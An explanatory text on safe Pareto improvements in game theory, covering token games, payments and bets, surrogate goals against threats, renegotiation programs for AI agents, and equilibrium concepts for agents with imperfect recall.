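The countries must also keep their promise when both regret it. After a clash of tokens, the coin flip may commit them to a war that gives each country −10, when both would rather cancel it and settle for 2. If they expected to cancel, writing "Navy" would never be worse than writing "Announce", and the token game would no longer match the original. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the countries keep their promise. A court that acts only when one side complains might not be enough, since neither side would complain about avoiding a war.

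### Which promises make an improvement easy to find?

A simpler promise is disarmament, in which players give up some of their actions. In earlier work on disarmament games, players did this to reach a chosen equilibrium. Here they want a game they can safely switch to without predicting how they will play it.

In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract, and each makes a high, medium or low demand. Alice is a lawyer and can hide loopholes in the fine print, which always benefits her. Bob therefore insists on a simple contract, although a flexible one would be worth more. Alice can promise their social circle that she will not use loopholes, so that breaking her word would hurt her more than the loopholes would help. Bob then has no reason to insist on a simple contract. They still have to settle their demands, but for every combination of demands, each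 gets exactly 1 more than before. In the published table, Bob is indifferent between simple and flexible contracts once the loopholes are gone, so a strict dominance argument works only if he also slightly prefers flexibility.

Deciding whether a game has any disarmament SPI is NP-complete, even if there are two players and only one of them can disarm. Checking whether a proposed disarmament is an SPI is equivalent to graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same except for the names of their points. There is no known polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, but most computer scientists doubt that it is NP-hard. Checking a proposal is just as hard if it removes only one action, because the check still involves determining whether the two reduced games match.

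Token games avoid this search because the players build a matching game themselves. If they can use lotteries, linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether an SPI exists. It can also find the SPI that maximizes a measure such as the players' total expected payoff under given beliefs, or one arbitrarily close to the best possible value if no SPI reaches it.

In a two-player game, whether an SPI exists depends mostly on which default outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no lottery over real outcomes would help one player without hurting the other. A token game must leave the payoffs of Pareto-optimal default outcomes unchanged, and it must turn each of a player's payoffs *v* into *mv* + *b*, with the same *m* and *b* for all of that player's payoffs. If two Pareto-optimal outcomes have different payoffs, each player has two payoffs that must stay the same, so none of the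 others can change either. If no possible default outcome is Pareto optimal, as in the seaway dispute, an SPI always exists. If exactly one pair of payoffs is Pareto optimal, the answer depends on where it lies among each player's other payoffs.

Ordinary Chicken has three Pareto-optimal outcomes with different payoffs, so this method does not work for it. Oesterheld and Conitzer's earlier version of token games could improve Chicken only because it let the players tell their representatives to pursue artificial payoffs.

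Players who dislike lotteries can assign a single real outcome to each pair of tokens, which guarantees them exact payoffs but leaves fewer improvements to choose from. For any fixed number of players, an algorithm can find these SPIs in polynomial time. The problem becomes NP-complete when there are many players and the payoff table is stored in compressed form.

A third kind of promise depends on what a player would have done by default. This requires a credible way to reveal the default, which rarely exists. For example, a player might be known to follow whatever a forthcoming paper recommends. In the Complicated Temptation Game, player 1 could then promise not to steal and to work on whichever project it would have chosen anyway.

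If all players can reveal their defaults, they can agree on a replacement for each bad outcome. An SPI exists whenever at least one possible default outcome is not Pareto optimal, and finding one is easy. In Chicken, for example, the drivers can agree to swerve if both would have dared. They do not need to assume that people play isomorphic games alike, because they never play a second game. But the revealed choices must be what the drivers would have done without the agreement, and a driver who knows that a double dare is now harmless has an incentive to claim they would have dared.

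If only one player can reveal its default, finding an SPI is NP-hard. The problem may be even harder than that, because the other players choose their own actions in the new game, and the new game's payoffs may match the original's in several ways. The promise is safe only if every match is good for everyone.

### Burning money and paying each other

These methods leave many games without an SPI. By March 2026, Sauerberg, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin and former visiting scholar at FOCAL, was looking for other kinds of promise to help in more games, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026). In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld added three promises about money to the token game.

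The oddest promise is to burn money or otherwise destroy some of one's own payoff. This can make an agreement better by helping to keep the token game isomorphic to the original. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, two players each choose Hawk, Dove or Crazy, and each action beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. If player 1 plays Hawk against Dove, the payoffs are 6 and 2. This is the only Pareto-optimal outcome that could happen by default, so the token game must leave it unchanged.

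Player 2 sometimes gets more than 2 by default and sometimes less. A line that keeps 2 fixed lowers player 2's payoffs below 2 if it is steeper than the original and lowers those above 2 if it is shallower, so player 2's payoffs cannot change. Player 1 never gets more than 6 by default, so its payoffs can all move halfway towards 6.

One of the default outcomes gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 nothing. In the token game, player 1 should get 5 and player 2 still nothing. The players have an outcome worth 5 to each, which dominance rules out by default. If they used it unchanged, player 2 would have a new reason to aim for it, and the two games would no longer match. Player 2 therefore promises to burn its 5, which leaves it with nothing, as in the default outcome, while player 1 gains 1.

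Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that if a two-player game has no safe Pareto improvement without money burning, any that money burning makes possible helps only one player.

Payments between the players are much more powerful, because then only the total payoff matters, not how the real outcome divides it. One example is a version of Chicken in which player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for daring while player 2 swerves.

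| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 6, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

No action is dominated, and two outcomes with different payoffs are Pareto optimal, so neither plain token games nor money burning can help. With payments, the players can use this token game:

| | Token Dare | Token Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Token Dare** | −6, −9 | 6, 1 |
| **Token Swerve** | 2, 5 | 3.6, 3 |

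Player 1's payoffs are now 0.8*v* + 1.2, and player 2's are unchanged. If player 1's token is Swerve and player 2's is Dare, then in the real game player 1 dares, player 2 swerves, and player 1 pays player 2 a sum worth 4. The payment changes their payoffs from 6 and 1 to 2 and 5. If both tokens are Dare, the players hold a lottery with an 88% chance that they really crash and a 12% chance that player 1 dares and player 2 swerves. In either case, player 2 pays player 1 a sum worth 1.2, which brings their average payoffs to −6 and −9.

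The general rule resembles the one for plain token games, with the highest total payoff in place of Pareto optimality. If no possible default outcome reaches the highest total available in the whole game, an SPI with payments exists, because the players can split the difference equally. If some default outcomes reach it, an SPI exists only if at least one player gets the same payoff in all of them, that payoff is the player's highest or lowest possible default payoff, and the player has some other possible payoff to improve. In the example, only one outcome reaches the highest total of 7, and it gives player 1 its highest payoff of 6. As with plain token games, linear programming can find the best SPI in polynomial time.

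The theory assumes that money is worth the same to both players, that no money is lost in transfer, and that neither player runs out of it. These assumptions are more plausible for two companies than for countries deciding whether to go to war, where one side may be unable to pay or may believe that no payment could make up for some losses.

### Selling a bet on the outcome

Payments cannot help in ordinary Chicken, where every outcome except the crash has the highest total payoff, 6, and each player's payoff differs across those three outcomes. The players could promise to swerve after two Dare tokens, but each must still end up with −9 to keep the games isomorphic. Swerving raises the total from −18 to 6, which leaves a surplus of 24. They cannot keep this surplus or give it to anything they care about, because either would change their payoffs.

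Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by having the players sell the surplus in advance. The players create a contract that pays its holder 24 if both tokens are Dare and nothing otherwise. They sell it to an outside bettor, split the price equally and then play the token game. In the real game they always choose an outcome with a total payoff of 6, such as both swerving, and use payments to produce the payoffs assigned to the tokens. After two Dare tokens, for example, both players swerve instead of crashing, and each pays the bettor 12, which lowers its payoff from 3 to −9.

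If the bettor expects the players to use the mixed equilibrium, two Dare tokens have a probability of 1/36, and the contract is worth 24/36 = 2/3. The players' expected total in this equilibrium is 16/3, so selling the contract for 2/3 raises it to 6, the highest possible total in Chicken. More generally, if the bettor pays the contract's full expected value, the players' expected total under the bettor's probabilities equals the game's highest total.

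The improvement is safe at any positive price, because each player gets its usual payoff plus half the price, however the token game ends. The players do not need to estimate the probability of a clash, let alone agree on it. Only the bettor needs an estimate, and the bettor has no bargaining position to protect by misstating it. The players act like insurers, since they receive a fixed sum at the start and pay out if the token game ends in a clash.

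This method works in nearly every game. It fails only if all the possible default outcomes have the same total and no other outcome has a higher one. This assumes there is a bettor who considers all of those default outcomes possible and will pay for any contract with a positive expected value.

The sale must not affect how the drivers play. A driver who could commit to daring before the sale could raise the price. The bettor, who profits from a clash, must have no way to provoke one. Each driver could also infer from a high price that someone expects both to dare. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that a third party hold the money and keep the price secret until the game is over.

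If nobody will bet, two groups of players with separate disputes can swap their contracts, so that each group pays its surplus to the other. Neither group has to estimate probabilities, and neither can lose from the swap, but each group's gain depends on how badly the other group's game goes.

### How often do these methods help?

Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared the methods on their random two-player games, 50,000 of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. They drew each payoff independently between 0 and 1. The table shows how often each method found an SPI, how often each player could gain from one, and how much the best SPI raised the players' total payoff on average.

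| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where each player can gain | Average increase in total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed agreement | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| One fixed agreement, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Altered preferences | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Altered preferences, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game, with money burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 |
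| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 |

Token games with payments produced an SPI in almost half of the games, about four times as many as any other method. But in 71% of those cases only one player could gain, as in the asymmetric version of Chicken. If each player must be able to gain, token games with payments do only slightly better than altered preferences with payments.

The average increases appear to count games without an SPI as zero. If so, the average improvement in games that do have one is about 0.33 for token games with payments and about 0.58 for a single fixed agreement. Payments thus add many improvements, but smaller ones on average.

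The results also depend on which actions the players can rule out. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld also removed actions dominated only by a mixed strategy, the figure for token games with payments rose from 46.3% of games to 51.6%. The figure for token games with money burning had the largest relative increase, from 10.6% to 16.4%. This 54.1% rise is slightly more than the maximum of 53.4% given in the paper's main text.

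A game with one SPI often has several, and the players have to agree on which to use. In the seaway dispute, the countries could add 1 to every default payoff instead of using 0.6*v* + 2. A country that expects to win would prefer this, because it would get 6 instead of 5. A country that fears a clash would prefer the original token game, where its payoff from a clash is −4 instead of −9.

Payments make this choice harder because they let the players redistribute the gains in many ways. With altered preferences alone, both players had the same favourite SPI in about 97% of the games that had one. With payments added, this fell to about 39%. When the players disagreed, one who accepted the other's favourite got an average of 46% of its maximum possible gain without payments, but only 7% with them. A compromise that maximised the product of the two players' gains gave each an average of 82%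 of its maximum without payments and 54% with them. These figures assume that both players know what each SPI is worth to the other, which real negotiators might hide or misjudge.

Random games are a reasonable way to compare methods, and the ranking stayed much the same when Sauerberg and Oesterheld drew the payoffs from a bell curve. But random games are a poor guide to how often SPIs exist in real disputes. Each side's payoffs are drawn independently of the other's, whereas in a dispute what is good for one side tends to be bad for the other. If one side's gain were always exactly the other's loss, no SPI could exist. But real disputes can include outcomes that are terrible for everyone, such as war, and avoiding one of these could be worth far more than the gains in a typical random game. The increases in the table are also calculated as if every outcome of the reduced game were equally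 likely, so they would overstate the benefit of preventing a war that was unlikely to happen anyway.

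## Would self-interested agents accept a safe Pareto improvement?

If every player adopts a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) and nothing else changes, every player ends up at least as well off. But a player may still refuse, either because it fears the others will bargain harder once a clash has become harmless or because it is holding out for a different improvement that suits it better. Even if everyone wants to join, players may raise their demands because they know an SPI is available, and some could then end up worse off than if nobody had thought of SPIs.

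Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that players can adopt an SPI in a program equilibrium. But a program game usually has many equilibria, and players with mistaken beliefs may not reach any of them.

### Giving threats a harmless target

Surrogate goals are the informal version of safe Pareto improvements. In Baumann's 2017 example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. She hopes Bob will now threaten to make the sphere instead. She gives in to this threat as often as she would have to a death threat, so Bob gets as much money as before. But if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere instead of killing her.

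DiGiovanni describes how a very small concession can give Bob the reason he needs to switch. Suppose Alice is as likely to give in to a sphere threat that would leave Bob worse off by 10 if he carried it out as to a death threat that would leave him worse off by 10.1. Bob then prefers the sphere threat, and neither of them has a reason to change their demands by more than a tiny amount. Whenever Bob carries out his threat, both are better off than they would have been with the death threat.

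The new goal has to meet several conditions. It should rarely matter in ordinary life, which is why Baumann chose such an odd object. Alice should also dislike larger spheres more, so that Bob would raise the stakes by building a bigger sphere rather than adding a death threat. And she must be unable to drop the goal later, because dropping it would free her from threats against it.

Baumann thought the change should make threats neither more nor less attractive to Bob. If it made them less attractive, he might punish Alice to discourage her from making the change, and he would target her life, since she does not yet care about the sphere. If it made them more attractive, the change would invite extortion. This balance is hard to maintain because the difficulty of carrying out each threat depends on circumstances, such as how easy it is to get platinum.

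### The price of private information

Alice may not know which threat Bob would find easier to carry out. Baumann pointed out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) that the sphere might look to Alice like the better target for Bob, while his private information makes him prefer to threaten her life. The surrogate goal then fails. Alice can reduce this risk by making the sphere a much more attractive target, but this weakens her bargaining position.

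Baumann modelled the loss in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019). Suppose that Bob's threat is fully credible, and that carrying it out would cost Alice 10 and Bob *C*. If Alice pays him *R* instead, she is 10 − *R* better off than if he carried it out, and he is *C* + *R* better off. Nash's bargaining solution maximises the product of these gains, (10 − *R*)(*C* + *R*), which gives

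*R* = (10 − *C*)/2.

If the death threat would cost Bob 4, Alice pays 3. If she picks a surrogate goal that would cost him only 2 to threaten, she pays 4. She has to weigh this extra payment against the better chance of diverting the threat from her life. Baumann used the model to show the direction of the effect and did not rely on its exact size.

Credibility is also a problem, because people usually infer what others care about from their actions. Bob can see Alice looking both ways before she crosses the road, but he never sees her doing anything about platinum spheres. If she spent resources on preventing them, he would be more likely to believe that she cares about them, but the new goal would then interfere with her old ones. AI systems might avoid this trade-off if their designers could make the systems' goals visible to others.

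### Would a protected agent bargain harder?

In 2021 Vojtěch Kovařík, later the first author of the lab's papers on simulation, examined a more basic objection. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this critique among works on surrogate goals.

In Kovařík's main example, bandits ambush a merchant's caravan and demand some of the goods. They can adopt an SPI by leaving their weapons at home, if the caravan responds to unarmed bandits as it would to armed ones. The table gives the merchant's payoff first.

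| | Armed bandits | Unarmed bandits |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the caravan gives in, both sides do better without weapons because fewer goods get damaged. If it resists, then without weapons nobody gets hurt and the caravan keeps its goods. Removing weapons therefore helps both sides as long as it doesn't change the caravan's response.

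But the merchant chooses how the caravan will respond. The bandits do better unarmed whatever the merchant chooses, and the merchant does better by resisting unarmed bandits. In the only equilibrium, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan resists, so the bandits get −1. Without the SPI, they would have got 3, assuming the caravan gave in to armed bandits by default. The bandit leader still wants to join, because −1 is better than the −2 from an armed ambush on a caravan that resists.

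One might not mind if the bandits gave up robbery and became farmers, for a payoff of 1. But in Kovařík's version with rangers, who charge for keeping the route free of monsters, the rangers leave and the merchant stops trading. The rangers' payoff falls from 3 to 1, and the merchant's falls from 3 to 0.

Kovařík concluded that an SPI works fully as intended only if everyone behaves elsewhere as if SPIs did not exist. This condition can fail even if nobody cheats deliberately. When many merchants compete, those who happen to send tougher caravans earn more, so tougher caravans become common. If the merchant can see in advance whether the bandits will be armed, they do best to reject the SPI and get a payoff of 3. Kovařík still expected SPIs to be useful in some settings.

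Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer already knew about the condition, and that it is not so unrealistic. If an agent changes its own goals immediately, it will make all its later decisions with the new goals. The condition can also hold in an isolated negotiation. Suppose two people each send a lawyer, and the two clients sign a contract to pay the lawyers only according to the payoffs of the modified game. Even if the lawyers know that these payoffs are artificial, they earn the most by taking them seriously, so a lawyer has a reason to ignore a client who begs him never to give in.

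A client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer in the first place. Oesterheld doubted that clients can easily tell how aggressive a lawyer is, while Kovařík suspected that people are better at this than they realise. Oesterheld also agreed that it would be a problem if someone who planned to hand their resources to an AI with a surrogate goal in 20 years let that plan change many of their other decisions in the meantime.

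The merchant could make a stronger promise, to resist only as often as it would if all bandits were armed. Kovařík accepted that this would remove the bandits' reason to stay armed, but did not see how to make such a promise. A world where nobody had thought of SPIs might be so different from ours that we can't tell what the merchant would have done in it. The objection therefore has an answer for isolated interactions and for agents that hand over all their later decisions, but not for long-running competition where people keep choosing new representatives.

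### Why compare an SPI only with the default?

Oesterheld has also described a gap in the justification for SPIs, which DiGiovanni restates formally. An SPI is certain to be at least as good as the default, but players who can bind themselves have other options. In the Demand Game, where two countries may send armies to claim a desert, Aliceland could order its commission to claim the desert with an army whatever happens. If Aliceland expects Bobbesia to see this order and back down, it expects a payoff of 2. The SPI does not guarantee that Aliceland will do at least as well as it would by giving this order.

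One solution is to find a change that improves on every strategy the players might choose, including aggressive commitments, so that no strategy has to count as the default. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé take this approach in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*.

Oesterheld suggested that an agent decide in two steps, first adopting a surrogate goal and only then considering other commitments. Any threats those commitments provoke will then have a harmless target. But this works only if the agent has not already committed to something else.

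### Which improvement should the players choose?

Players who agree to use an SPI may still disagree about which one, as in the seaway dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

Kovařík showed that agreeing on a safe Pareto improvement can be as hard as the original problem. In one version of Chicken, a player who dares alone gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If both swerve, each gets 1, and if both dare, each gets nothing. The players could replace the double dare with a lottery over who dares alone, but each would want a better chance of winning. If each submits a program that insists on a certain chance of winning and dares if the two demands are incompatible, every way of dividing the chances is an equilibrium. If the players aim for different equilibria, both may still dare.

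Oesterheld agreed that this can happen, but thought the cases that inspired surrogate goals were different. In those cases, the worst outcome is so bad that any SPI that can't be improved further makes it much better. The players may still argue about the details, but each has a lot to gain from any of the proposals. This makes it easier to accept the other side's favourite, though a stubborn player may still refuse.

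### How renegotiation works

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study players who each submit the program that seems best given their beliefs about the other's program. These beliefs may be wrong, so the players may not reach a Nash equilibrium. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this kind of outcome a subjective equilibrium.

In the main example, two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants choose the same time slot.

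If the assistants both choose Slot 1, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and Slot 3 gives each player 1. If the assistants choose different slots, both players get nothing.

Player 1 may believe that player 2's program will probably demand Slot 2 but give way to a program that always chooses Slot 1. Player 1 then does best to submit such a program. If player 2 reasons the same way, it submits a program that always chooses Slot 2, and both get nothing.

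To avoid this, each player can put its original program inside a renegotiation program. This also contains a rule that replaces some bad outcomes with outcomes that are at least as good for both players. The program runs as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs the original program as usual.
2. If both renegotiate, it works out what the two original programs would do against each other.
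3. It applies both players' rules to that outcome.
4. If the rules give the same replacement, it plays its part of the replacement. Otherwise, it plays the action from step 2.

Suppose both players' rules replace every mismatch with Slot 3. The original programs would choose Slots 1 and 2, so both renegotiation programs choose Slot 3 and each player gets 1.

Neither player has lowered its demand. The same is true in a more extreme example from DiGiovanni, in which two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it does not get it. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands, but if these clash, the agents try to seize control without using the device, which is still a conflict but a much less destructive one.

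Would each player choose to renegotiate? Suppose player 1 adds a renegotiation rule to its program. There are three possibilities:

- If player 2's program does not renegotiate, player 1's original program runs and nothing changes.
- If both programs renegotiate but their rules disagree, both play their original actions and again nothing changes.
- If the rules agree, both players do at least as well as before.

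Player 1 therefore loses nothing by adding the rule, however likely it considers each possibility. The argument assumes player 1 is certain that any program that does not end up renegotiating will treat player 1's new program exactly as it would have treated the original, without punishing the willingness to renegotiate. Player 1's original program must also treat a renegotiating opponent as it would treat that opponent's original program. Finally, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé assume that a player who expects the same payoff either way will choose to renegotiate.

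### What each player can be sure of

Players still have to agree on a replacement. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé make this easier by letting each program list a set of acceptable replacements. If the two sets overlap, a fixed selection rule picks an outcome that is Pareto-efficient within the overlap. If they do not overlap, both programs play their original actions. The players do not need to bargain over the selection rule, because they can get any given result under any rule by adjusting their sets.

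Each set can also depend on the other player's program. This matters because adding a modest outcome to a set helps if the other player would otherwise have rejected everything, but if the two would have agreed on something better, the selection rule might now pick the modest outcome instead.

The guarantee depends on what a player would get by giving in completely, which is the player's lowest payoff in any Pareto-optimal outcome. Matthew Rabin called the pair of these payoffs, one for each player, the Pareto meet minimum. In the meeting example, both payoffs are 1, which player 1 gets by accepting Slot 2 and player 2 gets by accepting Slot 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes the guarantee as a payoff at least as high as that of a player's least preferred trade.

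The meeting example shows how two stubborn players can reach this minimum. Assume they can use lotteries, so that intermediate payoffs are possible. Player 1 adds to its set all the outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. Player 2 adds all the outcomes that give player 1 exactly 1 and player 2 at least 1. The two additions share one pair of payoffs, 1 for each player, so the players can always agree on something.

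The offer is safe for player 1 because it gives player 2 no more than conceding would. If player 1 also offered, say, a payoff of 2 each, player 2 might remove player 1's favourite outcome from its own set to get the 2, leaving player 1 worse off than if it had not made the extra offer.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proved that each player is at least as well off, given its beliefs, if it adds outcomes of this kind to its set. If both players do this, each gets at least the Pareto meet minimum. In the version of Chicken where each driver loses 9 in a crash and a driver who swerves alone gets 1, each driver would get at least 1, even if they disagree about what is fair or who would have given way.

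The proof requires the following assumptions about beliefs and the selection rule:

- **No punishment for using sets.** If a program never renegotiates, it treats a program that uses sets just as it would treat the original program inside it.
- **No punishment for the minimum offer.** If player 1 adds only outcomes of the kind described above, player 1 is certain that player 2's set will stay the same or gain some of those outcomes, but will not lose any.
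- **A consistent selection rule.** If the players add outcomes that are at least as good for both as the one the rule would have picked, the new choice is also at least as good for both.

Players must also add the outcomes when doing so makes no difference to their expected payoff. Under these conditions, the result removes much of the selection problem, because no player can end up below the minimum while the players argue over which improvement to use. It also avoids the problem with defaults, because the original programs can be anything. But it does not address whether knowing they can renegotiate leads players to choose more aggressive programs to begin with.

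### Why renegotiation cannot guarantee more

The minimum can be far below what the players could achieve. If the two people flipped a coin between Slots 1 and 2, each would get 2 on average. One might hope they could get there by renegotiating repeatedly, with both gaining a little each round.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proved that this hope can fail. Suppose each player thinks that if it holds out, the other will probably concede almost everything by the last round, and that offering more would gain it nothing. Each then makes tiny offers and waits. If both raise their offers by 0.001 per round for ten rounds, they start at 1 each and finish at 1.01 each. Both gain in every round, and their beliefs satisfy all the assumptions above, but they end up far from 2.

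The proof covers games in which the players cannot all get their best payoffs at once. For any amount above the minimum, however small, and any number of rounds, some beliefs lead the players to gain no more than that amount. Guaranteeing more than the minimum therefore requires stronger assumptions about what the players believe. Real negotiators might still do better, since more accurate beliefs could lead to a better deal.

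### When must demands stay the same?

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda included DiGiovanni's return to the objection that SPIs encourage higher demands. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, as when insured people take more risks. A player may reasonably refuse to join an SPI if joining would lead the other to demand more. The agenda gives two conditions that could rule this out.

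Participation independence requires a player to make the same demands whether or not the other player joins the SPI. If player 1 meets this condition, player 2 does not weaken its bargaining position by joining. The condition holds automatically when the players simultaneously submit the renegotiation programs described above, because neither player can adjust its original program in response to the other's choice.

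Foreknowledge independence is stricter. It requires a player to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other player would not join. Suppose an AI demands 60% of a resource whether or not its rival joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the rival would stay out. The AI satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence.

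In Kovařík's example, the merchant and the bandit leader choose at the same time, so the merchant tells the caravan to resist whether or not the bandits join. But if the merchant had known that the bandits would bring weapons, it would have told the caravan to give in, for a payoff of 3 instead of −2. Participation independence is enough to make the bandits want to join, but the SPI's existence can still make them worse off.

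DiGiovanni considers the argument for requiring foreknowledge independence less clear, though some researchers think it important. One advantage is that an AI satisfying it does not become more dangerous to rivals that refuse to use SPIs. If the AI demanded more because it expected an SPI to make any conflict less harmful, and the rival then refused to use the SPI, the two could end up in a conflict with nothing to reduce the harm. DiGiovanni describes both definitions as provisional.

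### Doubts about the guarantee

The agenda also questions the assumptions behind the 2025 result. Real agents may not commit simultaneously. One might announce its commitment early to influence the others, and advanced AIs might respond to the reasoning behind a commitment as well as the commitment itself. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without simultaneous commitment, but says this needs a more careful check.

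The assumptions about punishment are also open to doubt. An agent may avoid studying its rival's program in detail because it fears the rival will exploit its reactions to those details. It might instead check only whether the rival uses SPIs, and bargain harder if it does. A player who expects this has a reason not to renegotiate.

Lukas Finnveden pointed out a flaw in the design. The programs offer the minimum to anyone who uses the same type of program, however aggressively that player renegotiates. Player 2 can therefore remove player 1's favourite outcomes from its set and still count on a payoff of 1, which undermines the argument that player 2 would not remove them. The obvious fix is to offer the minimum only to players who do not bargain harder against those willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni expects this to work but has not confirmed it formally.

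Each player must also be able to verify what the other's program would have done in situations that never arise. Otherwise, player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 has raised its demand because player 1 is willing to renegotiate. Verifying this is possible in theory if each player can read the other's program, but it would be much harder with a large AI system whose code does not reveal how it will bargain.

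Surrogate goals might need less verification. If people gave an AI a surrogate goal and let it make all their bargaining decisions, others might only have to check that it really had that goal. The AI would have no reason to demand too much, because it would care about the threats that its demands provoked. But if its owners had fixed its demands before giving it the goal, they would have chosen those demands knowing that any threats would not harm them. This method may therefore depend on adopting the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments.

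## Which equilibrium concepts fit artificial agents?

Safe Pareto improvements let players gain without determining which equilibrium they would have played. Someone who builds an agent usually has to choose an equilibrium, because the agent must act in every game it meets. The best equilibrium is generally harder to compute than an arbitrary one (NP-hard rather than PPAD-complete for two players). Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that AI researchers could often ignore this difference because many of their test games, such as Go, are two-player zero-sum games. In these games, every equilibrium strategy is as good as any other.

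Nash equilibrium can also be the wrong concept for artificial agents. When people reset software or run many copies of it, one run may have no information about the others. Games between such agents sometimes have no Nash equilibrium.

### A driver who cannot remember

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes several kinds of software that would have to act without remembering. A driving assistant, for example, might take over when the human driver makes a serious mistake but have to delete all data about the driver afterwards, so it cannot know whether it has taken over before. A recommendation system might run on thousands of phones that are out of contact for a day. In both cases, one can treat all the runs as a single player with imperfect recall.

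The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver passes two exits that look the same, and on reaching one cannot remember whether there was another before it. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and never exiting is worth 1. A driver with a good memory would continue once, then exit and get 4. The absent-minded driver has to follow the same rule at both exits. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. If the driver continues with probability *p* each time, the expected payoff is

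4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The expected payoff is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The driver does better by randomising than by following either fixed rule, whereas a single player with perfect recall never needs to randomise. The recommendation system has a similar reason to randomise, because the company would learn little about what people like if every phone showed the same content.

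An optimal plan is a strategy with the highest expected payoff as judged before the game starts. The driver's optimal plan is to continue with probability 2/3.

A weaker standard requires only that the player cannot gain by changing its behaviour at one decision point while its behaviour everywhere else stays fixed. Suppose a player chooses left or right, forgets the choice, and then chooses again. It gets 2 for choosing right twice, 1 for choosing left twice and 0 for a mismatch. Choosing left twice meets the weaker standard, however large the payoff for choosing right twice, because changing either choice alone would lower the payoff from 1 to 0.

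This standard becomes ambiguous when a player, like the driver, can face the same decision repeatedly without knowing it. In an EDT equilibrium, the player cannot gain by changing its behaviour on every visit to the decision, while in a CDT equilibrium, it cannot gain by changing its behaviour on a single visit. The names come from evidential and causal decision theory, which disagree about which of these changes an agent should consider. Every optimal plan is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium.

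With two exits, the three standards agree. The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability *p*, so the exits have weights 1 and *p*. Continuing on a single visit is worth 4 − 3*p* at the first exit and 1 at the second, for a weighted total of 4 − 2*p*. Exiting is worth 0 at the first and 4 at the second, for a weighted total of 4*p*. The two totals are equal only at *p* = 2/3.

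The standards lead to different results if there are three exits and only the third is worth anything, say 6. A driver who always exits gets 0. Continuing just once would not help, because the driver would then take the second exit, also worth 0. Always exiting is therefore a CDT equilibrium. It is not an EDT equilibrium, because a driver who continued with probability 2/3 at every exit would average 6 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 8/9.

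### Which of these can a designer compute?

An algorithm can find a single player's optimal plan in polynomial time if the player has perfect recall. Without perfect recall, the problem is NP-hard, which Tewolde and colleagues show with a game built from a logic puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A is true, B is false or C is true". In the game, chance picks one condition and the player gives a value for each of its three variables in turn. The player forgets which condition chance picked and what it has already answered, so its plan has one rule per variable. It gets 1 if its answers satisfy the condition and 0 otherwise. A plan that always gets 1 exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and deciding whether it has one is NP-complete.

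This theorem shows only that the problem is hard, but another of the paper's results gives designers a method. Tewolde and colleagues proved that a strategy is a CDT equilibrium exactly when it meets the usual first-order conditions for a maximum, meaning that no tiny change in its probabilities raises the expected payoff at a positive rate. Designers can therefore search for these equilibria with gradient ascent, which improves a strategy in small steps, though it can get stuck at a bad one. In the left-or-right game, a learner that starts with less than a one-in-three chance of choosing right at each decision will move towards choosing left twice.

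*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to several players. The table combines both papers' main results. "Quick to approximate" means that an algorithm can find, in polynomial time, a strategy that meets the standard to within a moderate error.

| | One player | Several players |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimal plan or Nash equilibrium** | Always exists; NP-hard to find | May not exist; very hard to tell whether it does |
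| **EDT equilibrium** | Always exists; quick to approximate if each decision has few options | May not exist; very hard to tell whether it does |
| **CDT equilibrium** | Always exists; quick to approximate | Always exists; PPAD-complete to find |

A penalty shoot-out shows how a Nash equilibrium can fail to exist. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets her choice, and chooses again just before kicking. The shot fails if her two choices differ. If they match, she wants the goalkeeper to dive the other way.

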